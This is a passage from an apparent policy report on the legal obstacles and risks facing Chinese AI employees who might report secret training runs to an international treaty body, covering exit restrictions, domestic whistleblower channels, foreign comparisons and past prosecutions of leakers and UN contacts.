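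Bloomberg's two reports are detailed and consistent with each other, but they rely on anonymous sources, and no published order confirms them. Because both came from Bloomberg, the second does not independently confirm the first.

There is less evidence on the chip industry. The September report mentions chip executives but not the engineers who design or manufacture chips. Asia Times (2026) interpreted the new border regulation as an attempt to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how in export-controlled industries, and Song and Guan list integrated circuits among the fields whose research staff deserve particular attention before they travel. Both sources support the view that chip engineers face closer checks, but neither reports a case in which one was refused permission to leave.

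The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* attributed the 2025 advice to worries about data leaks, technology theft and foreign companies poaching staff. Bloomberg's sources said the 2026 approval rules were not necessarily connected to Manus, though guarding against technology leaks remained a key aim. None of the reports describes the restrictions as aimed at whistleblowers, but they would still obstruct an insider report, because an engineer who cannot leave China cannot meet a treaty body abroad.

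The restrictions may also drive away some of the people China wants to keep. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers might have to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, said that "carrots are more important than sticks" in retaining talent (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). If more engineers left early, a treaty body would have more former insiders to speak to abroad, though fewer who knew about current projects.

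### Law, lists and employer practice

The restrictions have different authors and different legal force:

| Restriction | Who imposes it | Published legal basis | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and cooling-off period for secret posts | The employer and the authorities above it | State Secrets Law, Articles 45 and 46 | Designated personnel |
| Exit ban | The MSS, other State Council departments, courts and others | Counter-Espionage Law, Exit and Entry Administration Law, 2026 regulation | Named individuals |
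| Approval for selected private-sector staff | Government agencies, according to Bloomberg | None reported | People on an unpublished list and some of their relatives |
| Holding passports | The employer, apparently | No evident basis for ordinary private staff | Some DeepSeek research and development staff, as reported in 2025 |
| Advice to avoid the United States | National or local officials | None, since the advice was not a formal ban | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers |

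Officials could give the approval list a legal basis by designating the people on it as secrets-related personnel, who already need permission to leave China under Article 45, but there is no public sign that they have done so. Article 45 would not cover a spouse or child who does not hold a secrets-related post, so a relative who ignored the reported rule might not break any published law. The MSS could still impose a formal exit ban if it thought the relative's departure might harm national security.

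Song and Guan explain that an employer's internal approval and document-custody rules are separate from a formal exit restriction, which exists only when a competent authority has made the decision and notified the immigration service. An employee whose company holds their passport may therefore have no record against them at the border, but still cannot cross without it. The Passport Law forbids anyone to detain a passport illegally, and it lets courts, prosecutors and certain state agencies, but not private companies, seize one during a case. An employee could in theory demand the passport back, but this would draw attention to the planned trip. Falsely reporting it lost to get a new one could count as fraud, which can lead to detention and then an exit ban.

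There are no public figures on how many people need approval under the unpublished list or how often officials refuse it. The rule works mainly as surveillance if officials approve nearly every conference trip, but like an exit ban if they usually refuse.

It is also unclear whether anyone can appeal. The 2026 regulation requires officials to state the available remedies when they notify someone of a formal ban. The review provision in the Counter-Espionage Law covers penalties, compulsory measures and licensing decisions, but does not mention exit bans. There is no known procedure for challenging being on the list, and a person who never receives a written decision would have little to show a court.

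### Reporting from abroad

An insider could report much more safely from another country. Chinese officers couldn't seize the insider's phone or summon them for questioning there, although Chinese criminal law would still apply to the disclosure. The treaty body could interview the person over several days, confirm their identity and employment, and ask about gaps in their account. Vladimir Pasechnik's disclosures about the Soviet biological weapons programme depended on his having permission to travel to France.

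The people most likely to know about a secret training run are among the least likely to be able to leave China. Designated personnel on a military AI project need approval to leave, and a founder who knew that the government had ordered the violation might be on the unpublished list. Junior engineers at commercial laboratories face fewer known restrictions. Someone who schedules jobs on a cluster may know when a forbidden run took place but not seem important enough for officials to list. Other possible informants are already abroad, such as staff at overseas offices and engineers who have moved to foreign companies.

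An insider approved to attend a conference abroad could use the trip to meet a treaty body in person. The meeting might be hard to hide. Song and Guan advise companies to keep written records of sensitive employees' trips and to define in advance what information those employees may share. The insider would also have to choose between returning to China, where officers could question them, and staying abroad without having prepared to emigrate.

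Trying to emigrate can attract attention. Under the 2026 regulation, agencies that help people with travel and residence documents must register with the immigration authorities. They are forbidden to help officials, military personnel and certain others obtain foreign residence unlawfully, and they must report any violations they find. An insider from a military research institute who consulted such an agency might therefore reveal the plan to leave before disclosing anything.

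An informant who reports before leaving China might lose the chance to leave. If a treaty body questioned Beijing about a particular training run, the MSS could stop people who had worked on it from leaving while officers looked for the source. Colleagues who had said nothing could be stopped too, which would cut the treaty body off from other witnesses.

### Relatives who stay in China

People under the reported family rule would need the government's approval to move their families abroad before making a report. Officials would have an obvious reason for suspicion if a spouse applied to take the children abroad just before the executive left for a conference. Informants who are not on the list can still move their families without this approval, unless a relative holds a secret post or is subject to an exit ban.

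Bloomberg did not report why officials included relatives. The rule could be meant to make permanent departure harder, since an executive whose family remains in China has a strong reason to return. The report contains no evidence that officials have threatened relatives to silence anyone. But the rule would keep more relatives in China, where, as Carlsson noted, the security services can use them to pressure people abroad.

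An informant's child who was already studying overseas would not need exit approval to stay there, but might need it to return to university after a holiday in China. The informant could therefore warn the child not to come home, but this might reveal that something was wrong. Parents, siblings and close friends would usually still be in China. A treaty body could offer asylum or new homes to the relatives who got out, if its member states agreed, but it could not make China let the others leave.

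## Which domestic channels and protections exist

Any citizen, including an employee who cannot leave China, may report a violation to the Chinese authorities. Regulators in fields such as drug safety and securities trading pay insiders who do. But no known Chinese rule deals specifically with staff who report on AI development, and the existing channels are of little use when an authority ordered or tolerated the violation.

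### The right to complain and the ban on retaliation

Article 41 of the *Constitution of the People's Republic of China* (2018) gives citizens the right to criticise any state organ or state employee, and to report their lawbreaking or neglect of duty to the "relevant state organs". The organ that receives a report must establish the facts. Nobody may suppress the report or retaliate against the person who made it.

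This right is of limited use to an AI researcher. It concerns the conduct of state bodies and their employees, so it covers a private laboratory's violation only if an official was involved. It also covers only reports made to Chinese state organs, which excludes reports to a treaty body. The same chapter of the constitution obliges citizens to keep state secrets and forbids them to endanger the country's "security, honor or interests". Chinese courts do not normally decide cases on the constitution alone, so an engineer who lost their job would have to sue under another law.

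The nearest criminal protection is Article 254 of the *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China*. An official who abuses their position to retaliate against someone for a complaint, petition, criticism or accusation faces up to two years in prison, or two to seven in serious cases. The article covers retaliation only by people who work for state organs. Article 255 covers company leaders, but it protects only accountants and statisticians who resist breaches of the Accounting Law or the Statistics Law. It might protect a statistician who refused to falsify official figures on computing capacity, but not an engineer who refused to alter a training log.

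Article 254 would be hard to use against the security services. Officers who detained an informant for leaking secrets would say they were enforcing the law, and prosecutors would have to show that the officers were really punishing the informant for complaining.

An informant can also be charged with false accusation under Article 243. The crime applies only to people who invent facts to get someone prosecuted, and the article exempts honest mistakes. An engineer who misread a job log should therefore be safe from this charge.

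If a private company dismissed an employee for reporting it, the employee would rely mainly on labour law. If the dismissal was unlawful, the employee can ask for the job back or for twice the normal severance pay. The company could argue that the employee had broken a confidentiality agreement, and China has no general whistleblower statute that would settle the dispute. The Work Safety Law, however, explicitly forbids employers to dismiss staff or cut their pay for reporting safety problems.

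### Rewards for insiders

In July 2018, after a tip from a veteran worker, drug inspectors found that the vaccine maker Changchun Changsheng had fabricated production records for 110,000 doses of rabies vaccine, according to Caixin's *China Mulls Whistleblower System for Food and Drug Safety* (2019). The scandal led to the arrest of company executives. The following year, the central government adopted a national policy on inside whistleblowers.

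The State Council's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening and Standardizing In-process and Ex-post Regulation* (2019), which concerns how officials supervise operating businesses, calls for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious lawbreaking or major risks. Clifford Chance's *Whistleblowing in China* (2022) interpreted this as requiring both ministries and provincial governments to set up whistleblower protection systems. But the State Council document is an instruction to officials and does not itself give employees a right they could enforce in court.

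Li (2019), a lawyer at the Chinese firm JunHe, pointed out that the policy also leaves its main terms undefined. An engineer could argue that training an unsafe model was a "major risk", but would have to persuade a regulator. To distinguish whistleblowing from extortion, Li suggested considering the person's motive, whether the information is true, and whether the person tried internal channels first. That last step would be dangerous for an informant at an AI developer whose managers had ordered the violation.

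Regulators have since written rules for their own fields. In December 2019, the market regulator promised more encouragement and protection for company insiders, according to Xinhua's *China encourages whistleblowing to improve market regulation* (2019). Zhong Lun's *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors*, by a Chinese law firm, describes several of the rules that followed. The main schemes are:

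| Field | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market regulation | Individuals, with some exclusions | Major violations, including ones that seriously endanger people or property | Market regulators |
| Drugs and medical devices | Current staff, staff who left within the past year, suppliers and temporary contractors | Serious quality and safety problems | Drug regulators |
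| Securities and futures | Individuals and organisations | Illegal activity in these markets | The securities regulator |
| Work safety | Anyone | Major accident hazards and safety violations | Safety regulators at county level or above |
| Pollution | Anyone, with encouragement for company insiders | Environmental violations | Environment bureaus |
| Crimes by officials | Anyone | Bribery, embezzlement, abuse of office and similar crimes | Prosecutors or supervisory commissions |

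Securities whistleblowers can now receive rewards of up to 1 million yuan (about $143,000), according to Caixin's *China Raises Whistleblower Rewards for Securities Violations to 1 Million Yuan* (2026). The draft securities rules also allowed rewards for anonymous whistleblowers if they revealed their identity when the authorities asked. The drug and device scheme accepts only reports made under a real name.

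This securities scheme could occasionally help insiders report on AI. If a chip company listed in Shanghai hid a treaty violation from its investors, an employee might be able to report the false disclosure to the securities regulator. But the regulator would be investigating what the company told investors, and might never examine whether it had broken the treaty.

Market regulators pay only an informant who identifies the offender and provides important evidence that the regulator did not already have, and only if the case ends in a penalty. Someone reporting on AI would get nothing if officials stopped a violation without imposing a penalty. DLA Piper (2022) noted that people with a legal duty to supervise or report are also ineligible. This could exclude a laboratory's safety officer, who might know more than anyone else about a violation.

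Reporting channels and protections are most developed in work safety. China's reward measures for work-safety reports (2018) let any person or organisation report major hazards. The emergency management ministry's guidance on work-safety reports (2023) encourages both employees and the public to report by internet, telephone or post. Yunnan's provincial rules on work-safety whistleblowers (2023) define a whistleblower as an employee who reports on the provincial state-owned company where they work.

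Employers must also accept such reports internally. According to Liu (2024), a reporter for the state newspaper Legal Daily, a State Council committee gave high-risk industries such as mining and chemicals until June 2025 to introduce internal reward schemes for reporting hazards, and all other sectors until the end of 2025. In Liaoning province, 7,529 companies had already introduced them. AI companies should therefore have such schemes too, but the schemes cover accidents at work. Staff could use them to report data-centre batteries that might catch fire, but could not easily use them to report the model being trained there.

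**Environmental violations.** The environment ministry's reward guidance (2020) favours real-name reports and requires officials to protect the informant's lawful rights. An engineer could use this channel to report unapproved diesel generators running at a hidden data centre. Inspectors might then discover the site without the engineer mentioning an AI training run there, but they would have no reason to tell anyone abroad about the site.

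**Crimes by officials.** In 2016, the national prosecutors' office and two ministries issued rules to protect people who report crimes by officials, according to Law.asia's *New rules offer greater protection, incentives to whistleblowers*. Supervisory commissions, which share offices with the Communist Party's discipline inspectors, have handled most of these crimes since 2018. An engineer could use this channel to report an official who took a bribe to overlook an illegal training run, but not one who only followed a secret order from a superior.

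These protections may be weaker in practice than on paper. CECC's *China's White Paper on Corruption and Official Anti-Corruption* cited a 2010 Legal Daily report that 70 per cent of informants in cases of official crime had faced some form of retribution. The figure predates the schemes in the table, and no comparable recent figure exists.

### Rules that touch on AI

None of China's binding AI and cybersecurity rules described here has a clause specifically for employees of AI developers. Several let the public or users complain, and an employee could try to use those provisions.

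China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies that offer generative AI to the public to set up an easy way to complain and to publish how long a reply will take. Article 18 also lets users complain to the authorities if a service breaks the rules. Regulators can then require the company to explain its training data, model and algorithms. An employee who used the company's chatbot could complain as a user, and an inspection might uncover more than the complaint mentioned.

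However, the measures do not apply to companies or research institutions that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. They therefore do not cover a secret training run whose model the laboratory keeps for itself or supplies only to the military, which is the case that would matter most to a treaty body.

The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Library of Congress' *China* (2026). In CSET's translation, Article 15 lets anyone report acts that endanger cybersecurity to the internet regulator, the telecommunications regulator, the police or other relevant departments. Officials must keep the informant's details secret and protect the informant's lawful rights. This is the clearest protection among these rules for someone reporting an AI problem, but it covers only matters such as network intrusions and data theft. An engineer could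 report that the laboratory's AI system had broken into a hospital's network, but a training run above a treaty limit does not by itself endanger a network. The amendment also added an article on AI, which provides for better risk monitoring and safety supervision but does not create a way for employees to report.

An informant who uses Article 15 also has little control over who reads the report. A department that receives a report outside its remit must pass it to the department responsible, which could be the MSS if the report seemed to contain state secrets. Reporting anonymously would be difficult because the same law requires telephone and messaging companies to verify their customers' identities.

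Separate rules that took effect in November 2025 require network operators, which can include AI companies, to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules* lists thresholds such as disruption of essential services for more than 100,000 people or direct losses above 5 million yuan. Operators and the managers responsible may face heavier penalties if hiding an incident leads to severe consequences. Individuals can also report major incidents through the 12387 hotline, by email or online, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). These channels would help an employee whose company had concealed an AI system's attack on a power grid, but not one who wanted to report an unlawful training run that had caused no damage.

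China's AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance that a national standards committee published in September 2024 and updated a year later. The first version called for a mechanism to handle public complaints about AI risks.

Two groups of Chinese legal scholars have also published draft AI laws since 2023. These drafts have no legal force, so anything they propose for whistleblowers can only suggest what a later statute might contain.

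In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised dedicated safety teams, adversarial testing, data and infrastructure security, greater transparency and more safety research. The main commitments did not include protecting employees who report violations. Even if a company promised this, that would not bind the police or the MSS.

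### A company's violation and the state's

These channels are most useful when a company breaks a rule that the state wants to enforce. In the vaccine case, for example, the regulator wanted safe vaccines and had no reason to shield the company from inspection. The channels might also work against an AI company that hid a dangerous training run from Beijing, if the run also broke Chinese law. A domestic regulator might be unable to enforce a limit that exists only in a treaty.

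A report is less likely to succeed if local officials knew about the violation. A city government might protect a laboratory that brings investment and prestige, as Chinese local governments have often protected polluting factories. The employee could still complain to a ministry or central inspectors. That could work if the central government disagreed with the city, though higher offices sometimes send complaints back to the officials they concern.

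If the central government ordered the violation, no domestic channel is likely to stop it. The regulator receiving the report would answer to the leaders who gave the order, and China has no independent court or legislature that could overrule them. The order and the project records might also be state secrets, in which case sending them to an ordinary market regulator could count as a leak. An informant could reduce this risk by leaving out classified details, but the report would be less convincing.

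An employee often cannot tell which of these situations applies. An engineer may see that a training run has exceeded the limit without knowing whether the company hid it, a local official approved it or the central government ordered it. Reporting it to a ministry would be one way to find out, but if the ministry had approved the run, the engineer would have revealed their identity to the people they were reporting. A promise to keep an informant's name secret offers little protection when the office making it is involved.

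State investment and contracts make it harder to distinguish a company's violations from the state's. A company working on a model for the army might exceed a limit on its own initiative, and officials might decide to keep the result once they learned of it. The company's violation would then become a state violation, and officials would see the employee who first reported it as a security problem.

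### Whether Beijing would want early warning

Beijing would plausibly welcome some of these reports. If a company secretly broke an agreement, China could face sanctions or lose access to chips for something its leaders had not chosen to do. A dangerous model could also harm people in China first. The central government cannot inspect every laboratory continuously, and employees can supply information at little expense. The rewards in other fields show that officials already accept this argument, and the four-hour deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents shows that they want bad news quickly.

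This argument is strongest for companies that hide things from the state. Beijing might create a special channel that AI staff could use without contacting foreigners or risking an espionage charge. Such a channel would make undisclosed violations by companies less likely, which would benefit the other countries in the agreement.

It would be much less useful for checking China's own compliance. Officials who learned of a violation could stop it and inform the treaty body, stop it and say nothing, or let it continue. The first response would satisfy the agreement. In the other two cases, other governments would hear nothing, so they could not tell whether the violation had stopped.

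### Hong Kong and the United States

Hong Kong's Safeguarding National Security Ordinance has been in force since March 2024. As Winston & Strawn explain, it protects the state secrets of mainland China as well as Hong Kong's own, and makes it an offence to disclose, acquire or possess them unlawfully, or to try to leave Hong Kong with them. Unlike the mainland's secrecy law, it contains a limited public-interest defence, for what it calls a "specified disclosure". The disclosure must meet three conditions:

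1. Its purpose is to reveal something that seriously affects the Hong Kong government's ability to perform its functions lawfully, or a serious threat to public order, safety or health.
2. It goes no further than necessary.
3. The public interest in making it "manifestly outweighs" the public interest in not making it.

An engineer in Hong Kong who revealed that a laboratory's AI system was about to disable the city's hospitals might meet these conditions. Revealing that a mainland laboratory had exceeded a limit on computing power would be harder to defend, because exceeding it might pose no immediate threat to anyone. The ordinance also counts international organisations as "external forces", so someone who worked with a treaty body could face an espionage charge, which this defence does not cover. The defence also would not protect a mainland citizen from prosecution on the mainland. But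 it does show that a law protecting Beijing's secrets can include an exception for disclosures in the public interest.

The United States protects some AI whistleblowers without changing its secrecy law. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, bars developers of the most computationally intensive models from retaliating against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are protected if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Other staff can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report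 lawbreaking to the authorities. SB 53's future is uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law. It does not appear to have become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

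The Espionage Act has no public-interest defence, and neither California's act nor the federal bill adds one, so an American engineer could still go to prison for sending a classified AI project's records to a treaty body. Unlike a Chinese counterpart, however, an engineer employed or contracted by a US intelligence agency can take a classified complaint to an inspector general and, under a set procedure, to the intelligence committees of Congress. Members of those committees may belong to the party that opposes the president, so they could have a political reason to pursue a complaint that the administration would prefer to suppress.

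## How the laws have been enforced

China is not publicly known to have punished anyone for reporting an AI project to an international body, so anyone judging the risk has to rely on other cases. Courts have given the heaviest sentences, including death, to people who sold secrets to foreign intelligence services. Two journalists who were convicted of sending documents abroad, but were not paid for them, received final sentences of five and ten years. Several people who dealt with United Nations human rights bodies also went to prison, mostly for political offences rather than leaking secrets. The authorities treated two doctors who warned of epidemics more leniently, and officially cleared one of them after his death.

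### Paid espionage

The Chinese authorities regularly publicise convictions of technical staff and officials who worked for foreign spies, usually giving only a surname. People's Daily's *Researcher sentenced to death for selling state secrets after resignation* relayed an MSS article about Liu, an engineer. Global Times took the case of Zhu, another engineer, from Baomiguan, a social media account linked to the secrecy administration. CBS News' *Chinese official sentenced to death for spying and leaking "top secret" information* used the same account as its source for the case of an official called Ma.

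| Person | Material | Recipient | Money | Charge and sentence | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, former assistant engineer at a research institute | A large volume of classified files, copied before he resigned | A foreign spy agency that he approached | Sold very cheaply, sum not published | Espionage and illegally providing state secrets: death | March 2025 |
| Zhu, aerospace engineer | Photographs of aerospace, aviation and military documents | A foreign espionage organisation that recruited him | 596,400 yuan (about $88,000) | Espionage: 15 years | May 2026 |
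| Ma, official | 35 items, some of them top secret | A foreign intelligence service that recruited him abroad | More than 1 million yuan (about $150,000) | Espionage: death | November 2026 |

These cases are weak analogies for an insider report. All three men dealt with intelligence services for money, which exposed them to the heavier espionage charge. Zhu knowingly took tasks from a spy organisation and used its equipment. Ma signed an agreement with loyalty and confidentiality clauses and received monthly payments. Liu originally copied his files for revenge and blackmail, and tried to sell secrets again after his first buyer dropped him. An engineer who told a treaty body about one training run would have done none of these things.

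Liu's case is more useful as evidence about detection. According to the Ministry of State Security, he split up the files, bought anonymous SIM cards, used several aliases and communicated in prearranged codes. The ministry says its officers still monitored his contacts with foreign agencies and gathered evidence before arresting him. It has an interest in appearing hard to evade, and outsiders cannot check its account.

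Liu had also left his institute before he sold anything. In November 2024 the MSS announced a death sentence for Zhang, a former state employee with access to top secret material, according to The Independent's *Chinese engineer sentenced to death for leaking state secrets*. The ministry said foreign agencies had targeted Zhang after he left his job. Former AI staff who approach a treaty body could expect similar attention.

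Ma's case shows how a small disclosure can expose someone to blackmail. He first gave a foreign officer information that included an internal telephone directory, according to The Straits Times' *China sentences official to death for spying for foreign power*. A second officer then threatened to report him to the Chinese authorities unless he cooperated. A spy posing as a treaty official could use the same method on an engineer, first getting them to share one document unlawfully and then demanding more.

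### Unpaid disclosures abroad

In April 2005, a court in Changsha sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for illegally providing state secrets abroad. An editor at his newspaper had briefed staff on an official notice about security before the fifteenth anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Shi emailed his notes to a Chinese-language democracy website in New York, which published them under a pseudonym. The secrecy authorities certified the notice as top secret, and ten years is usually the minimum sentence for supplying a top secret item.

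Shi was convicted even though he had sent notes of a briefing rather than the document itself. He had used a Yahoo email account, and Yahoo gave the authorities records that linked the message to his newspaper's office. He left prison in 2013, after more than eight years.

In April 2015, a Beijing court sentenced Gao Yu, a 71-year-old veteran journalist, to seven years in prison for the same offence. The court found that she had sent a Chinese-language publisher in the United States a Communist Party circular known as Document No. 9, which warned officials against ideas such as constitutional democracy and a free press. The publisher denied that she was its source. State television had broadcast a confession by Gao, but she later withdrew it, saying she had made it because police were holding her son. In November 2015, an appeal court reduced her sentence to five years, and the authorities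 let her serve it outside prison because she was ill.

The Shi and Gao cases are closer to an insider report because both journalists faced the charge an informant would most likely face, and neither was accused of working for a spy agency. Neither document contained technical or military information. If courts accept that a circular on ideology is a state secret, they would probably accept that the records of a classified AI project are too. However, both documents had been formally classified, so an engineer with unmarked commercial records would have a stronger defence than Shi or Gao.

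A court may also treat the recipient of information as a spy agency even if the defendant thought he was dealing only with a diplomat. Dong Yuyu, an editor at the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, had met openly with foreign diplomats and journalists for years. Police detained him in February 2022 while he was having lunch with a Japanese diplomat, and in November 2024 a Beijing court sentenced him to seven years for espionage. His family said that the judgment described the Japanese embassy as an espionage organisation and the diplomats he met as its agents, and that no evidence supported the conviction.

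Many international organisations borrow officials from national governments, so prosecutors could make the same claim about a Japanese or American official on loan to a treaty body.

### Warnings about epidemics

In April 2003, Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired military surgeon in Beijing, wrote to Chinese state television and the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix to accuse the health minister of hiding the spread of SARS. The minister had announced 12 cases in Beijing, but Jiang wrote that one military hospital alone had 60. Neither broadcaster used the letter, but Time magazine published his figures within days. On 20 April, the government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor and raised the city's official count from 37 to 339.

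Jiang had let a foreign magazine print unpublished figures from military hospitals, which could easily have counted as state secrets. He received no money, and prosecutors never charged him. The following year, after he asked China's leaders to reassess the Tiananmen crackdown, the army detained him for about seven weeks and then restricted his movements for months.

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat group that patients linked to a local market had an illness he believed to be SARS. It was Covid-19. On 3 January, the police accused him of spreading untrue statements that had disturbed public order and made him sign a reprimand. He caught the virus at work and died on 7 February 2020. His death caused widespread public anger.

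The National Supervisory Commission, which investigates misconduct by officials, sent a team to Wuhan. In March, the team concluded that the police had reprimanded Li improperly. The Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers. In April, the provincial government named him a martyr, an official honour. Under China's infectious disease law, as revised in 2025, people who lawfully report a suspected outbreak are not liable if investigators later rule one out.

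Like AI insiders, the two doctors wanted to warn others about a danger that officials were hiding. Their treatment suggests that Beijing may tolerate a disclosure when the danger is already spreading and Beijing can blame lower officials or a single minister. Neither doctor exposed a secret order from China's top leaders. Li had also written only to colleagues inside China, and the investigators stressed that he was a Party member and did not oppose the system.

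Others who reported on the Covid-19 outbreak received no such vindication. Zhang Zhan, a former lawyer, travelled to Wuhan and posted videos from there on foreign platforms. In December 2020, a Shanghai court sentenced her to four years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a broad public-order offence. The accusations included giving interviews to foreign media.

Officials would have less reason to tolerate a report that a laboratory had exceeded a compute limit than they had to tolerate reports about an epidemic, because other people could not see the danger for themselves.

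### People who dealt with the United Nations

UN human rights bodies are the closest existing parallel to a treaty body. China has ratified several UN human rights treaties and reports to the committees that oversee them, but its citizens run a serious risk if they give those bodies information that contradicts the government.

Cao Shunli campaigned for citizens to contribute to the report that China submits when other UN members review its human rights record. In September 2013, officers stopped her at Beijing airport as she was leaving for a training course in Geneva. The authorities later confirmed that they were holding her, and the suspected offence was again "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". She became seriously ill in detention and died in March 2014 before any trial. Her supporters said officials had denied her proper medical care, but China rejected the allegation.

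Jiang Tianyong, a human rights lawyer, met Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, in Beijing in August 2016. Alston was there on an official visit, which UN experts make only with the host government's consent. Jiang disappeared on 21 November. In December, Alston expressed concern that the disappearance was at least partly a reprisal for Jiang helping the UN, according to UN News' *UN experts urge China to ‘immediately and unconditionally’ release human rights lawyer*.

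The accusation against Jiang changed while he was in custody. State media first reported that he was suspected of possessing classified documents and sending state secrets abroad, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Jiang Tianyong (江天勇)*. But on 23 December, the police told his family that he was suspected of inciting subversion. Four weeks later, the government was still telling UN experts that the case concerned secret documents and espionage, according to *Jiang Tianyong*, an entry in the reprisals database of ISHR, a Geneva human rights group.

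In November 2017, the court in Changsha sentenced Jiang to two years for inciting subversion. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that the court found he had gone abroad for training in how to overthrow the political system and had applied for money from "foreign anti-China forces". The court also cited his campaigns over domestic legal cases, according to CGTN's *Former Chinese lawyer gets two year sentence for inciting subversion*. The state had first accused him of a secrecy offence, but his conviction would not appear in a count of secrecy cases.

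Jiang left prison in February 2019, but UN reports describe years of house arrest and police surveillance at his parents' home afterwards. In May 2023, officials reportedly refused to renew his passport and turned down his parents' applications too. Police reportedly tightened their monitoring later that year, after his wife and daughter gave UN bodies information about him. The government told the UN that judicial authorities had taken "no coercive measures whatsoever" against him.

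The UN Secretary-General reports every year on reprisals against people who cooperate with the organisation. The 2025 report, United Nations (2025), includes these further cases from mainland China:

| Person | Contact with the UN | Reported consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Li Qiaochu, labour and women's rights activist | Met two UN experts on enforced disappearances online in September 2020 | Three years and eight months for inciting subversion, then police surveillance |
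| Chen Jianfang, activist | Campaigned for public participation in China's UN review and published a tribute to Cao | Four and a half years for inciting subversion, then confinement at home under guard |
| Li Wenzu and Wang Qiaoling, wives of human rights lawyers | Cooperated with Alston during his 2016 visit | Surveillance of their families, and exit bans because their travel could "endanger national security" |

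The effect of UN contact is hard to isolate in these cases because most of these people were already active in causes that the government opposed, and the police might have detained some of them anyway. None was an employee disclosing an employer's records, so the cases are better evidence of the risk of contacting the UN than of the risk of disclosing a particular kind of information. They show that China's membership of an organisation does not by itself protect citizens who give it unwelcome information. An AI engineer with no history of activism might attract less suspicion at first, but would be passing on information that the state had stronger legal grounds to protect.

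On 18 July 2025, the Chinese government rejected the allegations of reprisals. It told the UN that the state protects people engaged in "normal exchanges and cooperation" with the organisation, and that nobody should use false claims of reprisals to interfere in lawful court proceedings. Two Hong Kong activists living abroad, Anna Kwok and Carmen Lau, had met foreign officials and called for sanctions, which the government said threatened national security and was not legitimate cooperation with UN human rights bodies.

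The government thus reserves the right to decide which contact with the UN is normal or legitimate, and it could do the same with reports to a treaty body. China's replies often describe the person's alleged crimes without addressing whether this contact contributed to the arrest. In Jiang's case, the UN noted twice that the government had not addressed the allegations of reprisals.

In Hong Kong, even a complaint to a UN body may bring legal trouble. After a UN working group received a submission about the detention of Chow Hang-tung, a jailed activist, the Hong Kong government suggested in its reply that the submission might amount to criminal contempt of court. After the working group found her detention arbitrary in May 2023, prison staff reportedly placed her in solitary confinement nine times between June and December.

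People also face surveillance at international meetings outside China. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reported that suspected proxies for the Chinese government had watched or harassed activists at the UN's Geneva headquarters. The Secretary-General's report describes how strangers challenged Abduweli Ayup, a Uyghur linguist, at a UNESCO conference in February 2025 after he spoke about the Uyghur language. Someone also followed and filmed him. A treaty body that interviewed Chinese staff at its headquarters would have to consider that someone might be watching the entrance.

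The UN reports undercount reprisals because victims may be too frightened to appear in them. In 2025 the Secretary-General left out verified allegations about two countries to protect the victims, and noted that 62 people in one unnamed country had refused to deal with the UN for fear of reprisals. He warned that receiving few or no allegations from a country is not necessarily a good sign. In *UN Report Exposes Reprisals against Human Rights Defenders in China*, Chinese Human Rights Defenders welcomed a decade of such reporting but argued that the UN had to do more to protect the people concerned.

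### Technology workers

The best-known recent disclosure from inside Chinese AI concerned alleged copying rather than safety. On 4 July 2025, an account called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, an American code-sharing site, alleging an "extraordinary correlation" between one of Huawei's Pangu language models and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* (2025). Huawei's AI laboratory replied the next day that it had developed and trained its model independently, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

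An anonymous author then alleged on GitHub that Huawei had relied on other companies' models to catch up with rivals such as DeepSeek. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* described the author as an employee, while Emerging Technology Observatory's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) called them a former employee. There is no sign that anyone paid the author for the post. Neither the author's identity nor what happened to them appears to be public.

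The episode shows that someone claiming inside knowledge of a leading Chinese AI project was willing to publish allegations on a foreign website. It is weak evidence about the legal risk, because the allegations embarrassed a company but did not reveal a state project or a breach of an international agreement. However, Huawei is an important supplier to the Chinese state, and the post undermined the company's claim that it could train strong models on its own chips.

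In March 2019, Chinese programmers used GitHub to protest against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. Several Chinese web browsers blocked the protest page, but there were no widely reported prosecutions. The programmers were complaining about conditions already well known in the industry, and thousands of people supported the page, so no single author stood out.

An individual in a dispute with an employer is more exposed. Li Hongyuan, who had worked for Huawei for over a decade, said he reported fraud in his department before leaving in 2018. The police later arrested him on suspicion of extorting about 300,000 yuan from the company, money he said was his severance pay. He spent 251 days in detention. Prosecutors dropped the case in August 2019 for lack of evidence, after his family found a recording of his severance negotiations, and he received about 107,000 yuan in state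 compensation. Huawei said it had been entitled to report suspected wrongdoing. The case shows how a company can turn a dispute with an insider into a criminal investigation, although it involved no secrets or foreigners.

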